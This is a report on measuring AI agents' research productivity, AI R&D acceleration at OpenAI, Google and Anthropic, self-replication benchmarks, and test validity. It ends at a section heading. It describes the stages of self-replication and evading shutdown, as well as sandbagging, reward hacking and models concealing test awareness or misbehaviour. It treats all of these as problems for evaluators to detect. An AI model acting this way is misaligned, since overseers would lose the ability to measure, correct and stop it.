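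By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. This spending was 62% higher than in September, but OpenAI attributed some of the increase to more expensive models and to changes in the models and their scaffolds. Running time and spending are easy to measure, but they are inputs and don't show how much work the agents completed.

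Success is more informative but harder to measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to read the sessions and judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, used an updated method and measured the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

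Both the outcomes and the task lengths are estimates. For the September figures, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 35 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 25 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Reports of such a rate should therefore include the share of uncertain tasks.

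In real use, nobody times a person doing the same work, so the time has to be estimated. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Such estimates can reasonably describe the size of a change, but they tend to overstate the time saved, because without an agent the engineer might have written something shorter or not made the change at all.

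The success rate can change with the kinds of tasks people delegate, even if the models stay the same. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving finished models. If a team delegates only these two kinds of work and monitoring makes up a fifth of its requests, its overall success rate is 36%. If the team learns what agents are good at and raises that share to three fifths, the rate becomes 57%. That increase is nearly as large as the 23-point increase OpenAI reported.

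Delegation can also lower the success rate and hide real progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. An evaluator can remove part of the problem by calculating the success rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates with fixed weights. A stronger check is to save a sample of March's requests, with copies of the files, and give them to October's model.

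Some of the remaining 75% of tasks on serving code may have succeeded after a person helped, although TechRadar's summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents them all as failures. The 25% figure is the right one for a company deciding whether it still needs engineers on hand, but it is too low for one deciding whether agents are useful at all.

OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Both changes fit colleagues' accounts that agents have become good at troubleshooting. But high-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote in August, and researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgment.

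### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google has begun to publish similar internal data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and limits. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used the Google and OpenAI data to criticise forecasts based on tests. He had already argued against a runaway acceleration in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converts it into the time horizon METR would be expected to find. Naam then compares this horizon with the length of real tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company. This gives the ratios mentioned earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the most capable model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.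 These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure, because two rates are enough to determine METR's logistic curve. If each band of tasks is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), October's rates of 46% and 35% put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. This is close to Naam's figure, though it is an extrapolation well below the task lengths measured.

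The same calculation casts doubt on Naam's claim that progress in real use lags far behind the forecasts. March's rates give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, so by that standard there was hardly any progress in seven months. But the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, which is within METR's published range of under four months to about seven. The agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve also became shallower, which kept the 80% horizon low. Changes in delegation may have affected both results.

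Naam's essay also takes up three objections from readers, and each has some force.

One possibility is that the index is the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour figure comes from the conversion and is well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. METR did measure Claude Opus 4.6 in February and put its 80% horizon at about an hour, only about five times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap for October's stronger models is presumably larger. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the conversion, but there is still a gap without it.

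Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with internal data from OpenAI and Google. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 well, because for those Naam matched the test estimates to the models in the internal data. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. According to The Rundown AI's description of Anthropic's index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

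The most interesting objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers ask agents to find bugs that don't exist or to get unworkable ideas to work. Evaluators try to remove such tasks from tests, but usage records include them. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, this alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. If 20% are impossible, an agent must succeed on all the rest to reach 80%.

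Counting every intervention against the agent has a similar effect. In Anthropic's records, 7% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help to continue, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed what they wanted. None of these interruptions shows that the agent would have failed.

Together these effects could explain much of the 33, but probably not all of it. The messiness of real work also lowers success. METR expected something like this, predicting in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using a test horizon to decide how long an agent can work alone in a particular company. It would be stronger evidence about the agents themselves if someone had also measured how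 often human researchers succeed, without help, on the same requests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that agents are automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

### Does handing over the work save time?

An agent can succeed often and still take more time than it saves, because people have to write the request, wait, check the result and repair it. Usage records alone can't show this, because they don't include the same person doing the same work without AI. METR ran a randomised trial to try to provide that comparison.

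In a METR study, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers believed AI had sped them up. The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is a lasting reason to distrust people's own estimates.

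METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The cut was 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include no effect.

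These averages probably understate the benefit, because the developers who expected most from AI stayed out of the study. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

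Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to 2 hours each. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%.

Agents also made it unclear which hours to count. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so someone who supervised three agents for two hours might record two hours or six. Some tasks assigned to the group without AI were never finished, and one developer completed none of them. Other developers said that code quality or the amount of documentation differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time could involve different amounts of work.

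An outside reanalysis gives some idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and a larger but still modest 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This can't settle the question, because the most extreme tasks never entered the trial. In a later progress report, METR said the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The interviews and the direction of the bias support that claim, but the measurements alone do not.

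Less controlled evidence points to larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, people reported that AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The difference makes sense if AI mostly speeds up work that people would otherwise have skipped. The same respondents estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

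Output can also be a misleading measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That may not hold, since maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their tests.

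METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer stops people from holding back particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users may still refuse to join. An employer is better placed to run such a trial because it decides what its staff work on. It could randomly choose which projects use agents for the next few weeks and count the results that reviewers accept. Counting results would avoid having to decide how many hours someone worked while three agents were running.

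## Testing for self-replication and automated AI research

Evaluators test for self-replication and automated AI research separately from an agent's general skill. An agent self-replicates when it copies itself to new computers and pays for them without human help. It automates AI research when it does the work that produces better AI. Either ability could leave the people who are supposed to correct an AI's mistakes unable to do so.

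### How each ability could weaken human control

An agent that had copied itself to other machines would be much harder to stop if it behaved harmfully, though copying does no harm in itself. A company can switch off a misbehaving agent, withdraw its passwords or retrain the model because the agent runs on computers the company controls. None of this would work on an agent that had copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to machines it rented with its own money, and closing one account would leave the other copies running.

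A runaway copy of an AI agent probably wouldn't last long, and an agent that can copy itself may never try to. The strongest models need expensive chips, and the companies that rent them out check their customers and cut off those who don't pay. To pay for chips, the copy would have to compete for work with newer models that other people run legally. These obstacles shrink as cheaper hardware becomes able to run capable models. An agent inside an AI company also faces fewer of them, because it already has computers and passwords. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers this case, which METR calls rogue deployment, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

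The worry about automated AI research is that if each model helps build the next, new models could arrive too quickly for anyone to test one before its successor is in use. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months. At ten times today's pace, an eleven-week safety review would take as long as about two years of progress at the current rate.

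Whether that happens depends on a feedback loop. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. The main objection is that experiments need computing power as well as labour. If computing power grows no faster than before, a company could have a huge number of automated researchers waiting to use the same machines. Davidson thinks recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, but that computing power could still become the limit later, so runaway acceleration "could go either way". Even without runaway acceleration, he expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

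### RepliBench

GPT-4o scored zero for self-replication in 2024, but that score didn't show how many of the steps it could do. The UK AI Security Institute designed RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) to measure the steps separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four parts of the problem: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The families include easier and harder versions of the same challenge, so an evaluator can see how difficult a task must be before an agent fails.

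The Institute tested five models in early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models could rent cloud computers and get model weights out of lightly protected systems. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving fast.

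Those scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is a generous standard. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. This standard is fair when failure has no consequences, but a real agent that failed an identity check nine times might lose its account. The agent also has to get through every stage. If it had a 50% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 6% of the time.

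Testing the stages separately can also make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that fails one stage could still replicate if a person did that stage for it, or if it found a route the testers hadn't thought of. Scores on individual stages are therefore most useful for tracking how quickly agents are improving. To find out whether an agent could replicate from start to finish, evaluators need to have it attempt all the stages in sequence in a sealed environment.

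In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so that assessment can't rule out self-replication by the best models of late 2026.

### From task scores to a rate of progress

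In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR tested the model's ability to do AI research with a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A good score shows that an agent can do one kind of AI research, but not how much faster a company with thousands of such agents would produce its next model.

To estimate how much an agent speeds up AI progress, the evaluator needs to know how much of a researcher's time the agent affects. If an agent makes coding ten times faster, but coding takes up only 40% of the week, the researcher finishes a week's work in 64% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.6. The evaluator also has to allow for the computing power that experiments need. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, research output is a product of powers of labour and computing power. If both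 matter equally, doubling the labour without adding computing power raises output by only 41%. Developers also improve models partly by training them with more computing power, and faster research doesn't speed up that part.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this calculation in reverse, starting from models that improve twice as fast as before. If research and computing power normally each account for half of the improvement, research has to go three times as fast for the total to double. If research accounts for two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times because it is uncertain how much of the faster progress is due to AI. With labour and computing power equally important, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because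 faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour had a weight of 70% in the formula, it would have to increase by a factor of only 2.7 to 4.8, before any allowance for harder discoveries. With a weight of 30%, the factor would be 10 to 39. Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff report. This is weak support, because the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

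### What METR found at Anthropic

METR used a more direct method in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to work out why. The assessment is the most detailed outside study of this question at any AI company.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. It therefore relied on Anthropic's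 records for their scores.

Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most employees. A model can help with research inside the company for months before its public release, and some models are never released. A study that uses only public release dates will therefore date progress too late and leave out the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The opening of AP's report (2026) omits this restriction and describes Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly". The gap Naam found between benchmark results and real research is a reason to keep the restriction.

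The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about the range of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the main analysis understates Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

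METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert the 80% into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This fits a multiplicative split of a twofold total speed-up, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. For total speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, the same method gives 1.2 and 2.4. AI speeds up the work mostly by helping people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

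### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

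Outsiders can still argue about the AECI trend because METR published it, but they can't check the 80% estimate because the reasons for it were redacted. They also can't check how much room there is for further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, repeats METR's finding that there is no obvious barrier to it, but notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis supporting that finding.

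Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for not publishing them, but a weaker one for letting only one outside group see them, since a second group could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules.

METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticised redactions, which gives some reason to doubt how freely any invited evaluator can speak.

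### Is AI the cause?

A speed-up in the index could come from a single unusually good model. Suppose a company's scores normally rise 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 6 points through a new training method. The company gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, and then goes back to gaining 15. To rule this out, an evaluator needs to see scores keep rising at the faster rate over several later models.

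Some of these scores come from unreleased models at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, but that the internal models' scores can't. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the scores and finds that a jump followed by a steeper trend, 1.63 times the old slope, also fits them quite well. On this reading, the acceleration is lasting but smaller than METR's estimate.

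*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, raises a harder objection. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which could be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

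This objection explains both why the faster pace began and why it has lasted, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main reason the pace has kept up. The published figures alone establish the acceleration fairly well, but they don't show what caused it.

### The thresholds in developers' policies

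A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises further checks or safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one for AI research. The table uses the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
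|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | High: equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at similar cost |
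| How fast AI improves | Two years of progress in one, plausibly due in substantial part to AI | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, through use of the model |
| What follows | Closer monitoring, security research, alignment assessments and public risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, with a higher level for full automation than for acceleration |

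Some of the thresholds are much higher than others. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, so a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number, which leaves more to the company's judgment. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which suggests the company doesn't think it has reached its threshold.

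The companies also rely on different evidence. OpenAI uses automated tests to decide when to conduct "deep dives," which can include expert judgment. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress applies to a series of models, so testing a single model can't show whether the threshold has been reached.

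None of these documents treats self-replication as a separate threshold with fixed consequences. OpenAI lists it as a subject for research. Google DeepMind looks at whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers autonomy under the heading of misalignment in high-stakes settings. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably contain most of the harm.

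Anyone using these thresholds should check the policy's date, because three new versions took effect between late April and early July (Anthropic, 2026).

### How Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold

Anthropic's rule for the pace of progress requires more than a simple doubling. To meet it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. The baselines are the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it would less than double the pace of model progress.

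In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had seen both versions, criticised the difference. It calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators, which are meant to show acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97. "Roughly 2" would have been a more informative description of that figure than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold,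 though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Anthropic then changed its position in a series of filings for its stock market listing. In the original filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything it had seen in its current models.

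One day earlier, on 9 November, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. That judgment about one model is compatible with the company's 10 November statement about its expected rate of progress.

Deciding based on expectations makes sense here because benchmark trends reflect research done months earlier, so a developer that waits for clear results will take precautions too late. METR's estimate couldn't have settled the question anyway, since its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and above 2. The estimate also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. If 2024 and early 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR says is possible, a doubling from that pace may fall short of a doubling from Anthropic's best pace.

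Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation because its basis is secret. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The announcement was hardly a surprise, since Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, had already concluded that Anthropic was past the threshold. But if Anthropic had decided from the same forecasts that it was not past the threshold, outsiders would have had just as little information for checking that decision.

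The measures that Anthropic's policy attaches to this threshold are mostly plans. The company intends to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from insiders, both human and AI. It also plans to search for ways around its safeguards more effectively than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Its more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige it to stop or slow down.

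### Failed tests and broader arguments

For years, developers could rule out dangerous autonomy by showing that their agents failed at easier tasks. An agent that can't do those tasks, even after serious elicitation, almost certainly can't do the dangerous activity. The reasoning is simple, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but the evaluator has to check that the agent was trying. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

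Developers lose this kind of evidence once the agent passes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's interpretation of that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated. Passing doesn't show that the agent is dangerous, since the tests were easier than the real tasks. The developer then has to argue from other evidence, such as trends, staff surveys and records of what agents do inside the company.

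METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests supported the conclusion and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

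The February case also shows why independent tests remain valuable even when they can no longer settle the question. By September, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. An evaluator in that position can find errors in a company's argument but is less likely to notice what the company left out.

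Tests that a model fails are the better basis for concluding that it is below a threshold, as long as harder tests can be built. After that, the developer has to rely on a broader argument, and it should publish its central estimate and range as well as whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold. If the range includes the threshold, the developer should act as though it has crossed it, at least when the consequence is more monitoring and reporting, because a false alarm would then be a fairly small burden. The burden would be much larger under a rule like OpenAI's Critical level, which halts development, and this gives a company a strong reason to read uncertain evidence in its own favour. Someone other than the developer should therefore make the final judgment for a threshold of that kind.

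## Keeping a test valid when the agent can recognise it, cheat or leave it

An agent can fail a test because it wasn't trying, or pass without doing the task as intended, and in either case the result doesn't show whether it has the ability being tested. Evaluators can't safely rule out either possibility with the strongest models of 2026, which often suspect they are being tested and sometimes look for ways around the scoring. Some have broken into other organisations' computers during an evaluation.

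### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. An evaluator can find stated recognition by reading the model's written reasoning. Unstated recognition appears only in the model's internal activity, so detecting it requires interpretability tools and access to the model's weights.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a test the Institute ran before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

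Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The earlier models Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 reached that score in 36%, 35% and 32% of transcripts. In the spring, Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing it down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

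These numbers measure whether a model considered a possibility, acted on it or silently suspected it, so they don't form a trend from 29% to 96%. The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence that awareness is growing, because Anthropic scored those models on the same scale. But cheema points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

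That omission matters a lot for conclusions about behaviour. Suppose an agent behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If those runs resembled real use, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. But if the agent considered in 96 of the runs that it might be in a test, only four show how it behaves without that thought, and four good runs are too few to rule out a misbehaviour rate of 50% with the same confidence. This is the worst case, because an agent may consider the possibility and still behave as it would have anyway.

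When a model suspects a test, conclusions about its ability are less vulnerable than conclusions about how carefully it behaves, because it can choose to be more careful but can't give itself skills it lacks. A model that speeds up a trading program by a factor of 30 without cheating has the ability to do so, even if it suspected a test.

The exception is deliberate underperformance, in which a model fails tasks that it could complete. Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model that passes half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could pass 70% of the tasks but deliberately fails a third of those scores about 47% and avoids the extra security. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator did too little to elicit it, or that the model failed on purpose. This possibility most weakens safety arguments that rely on a model having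 failed tests.

A model that is deliberately underperforming would typically fail in ways that don't fit the rest of its record, such as missing a step in a dangerous task after handling the same step in a harmless one. Evaluators can look for this with matched pairs of tasks. They can also read the model's reasoning, as METR did for GPT-5, though a model may not write its intention down. A stronger check is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct solutions, which may bring out a withheld skill but is unlikely to teach a difficult new one.

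In tests of behaviour, the evaluator's best response is to measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic did this in its investigation of the incidents described below. It restarted a model partway through a recorded run, edited the evidence so that the surroundings looked more or less real, and checked whether the model's actions changed. If a model oversteps in 2% of runs that look like tests and 10% of runs that look like ordinary work, 10% is the better forecast of how often it will overstep when a company uses it.

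### When the agent cheats

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It inflates ability scores because an automatic grader records a pass either way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating rates didn't clearly rise or fall with ability, and the Institute concluded that the details of a model's training strongly influence them.

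Evaluators need to check for cheating by looking at what the agent did, because asking the model afterwards is unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and agree on any score changes before METR calculates a time horizon. NIST, the US standards agency, also had people confirm every case of successful cheating its transcript-reading tool found. One type it looks for is "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have had in the realistic setting.

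Reviewing only the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating that wasn't flagged, which both NIST and the Institute warn is possible. To estimate how much remains, reviewers can read a random sample of the unflagged passes. If they find no cheating in 60 of them, they can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the unflagged passes involve cheating, assuming they would recognise it.

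The evaluator then has to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeding honestly on three, cheating to succeed on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs. The agent's real ability could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, because nobody knows how many of those four tasks it could have done honestly.

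This choice ruined a published measurement in June 2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

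The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR estimated in November. Discarding the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It based its judgment that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

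Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default for a company that wants to know how much honest work it will get. Doing so is less cautious for a safety decision, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task for every model in the comparison. The evaluator should also state the rules explicitly, since METR thinks prompts and exact task wording can influence how often models cheat.

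A very low rate of cheating can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

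### Cheating that spreads between agents

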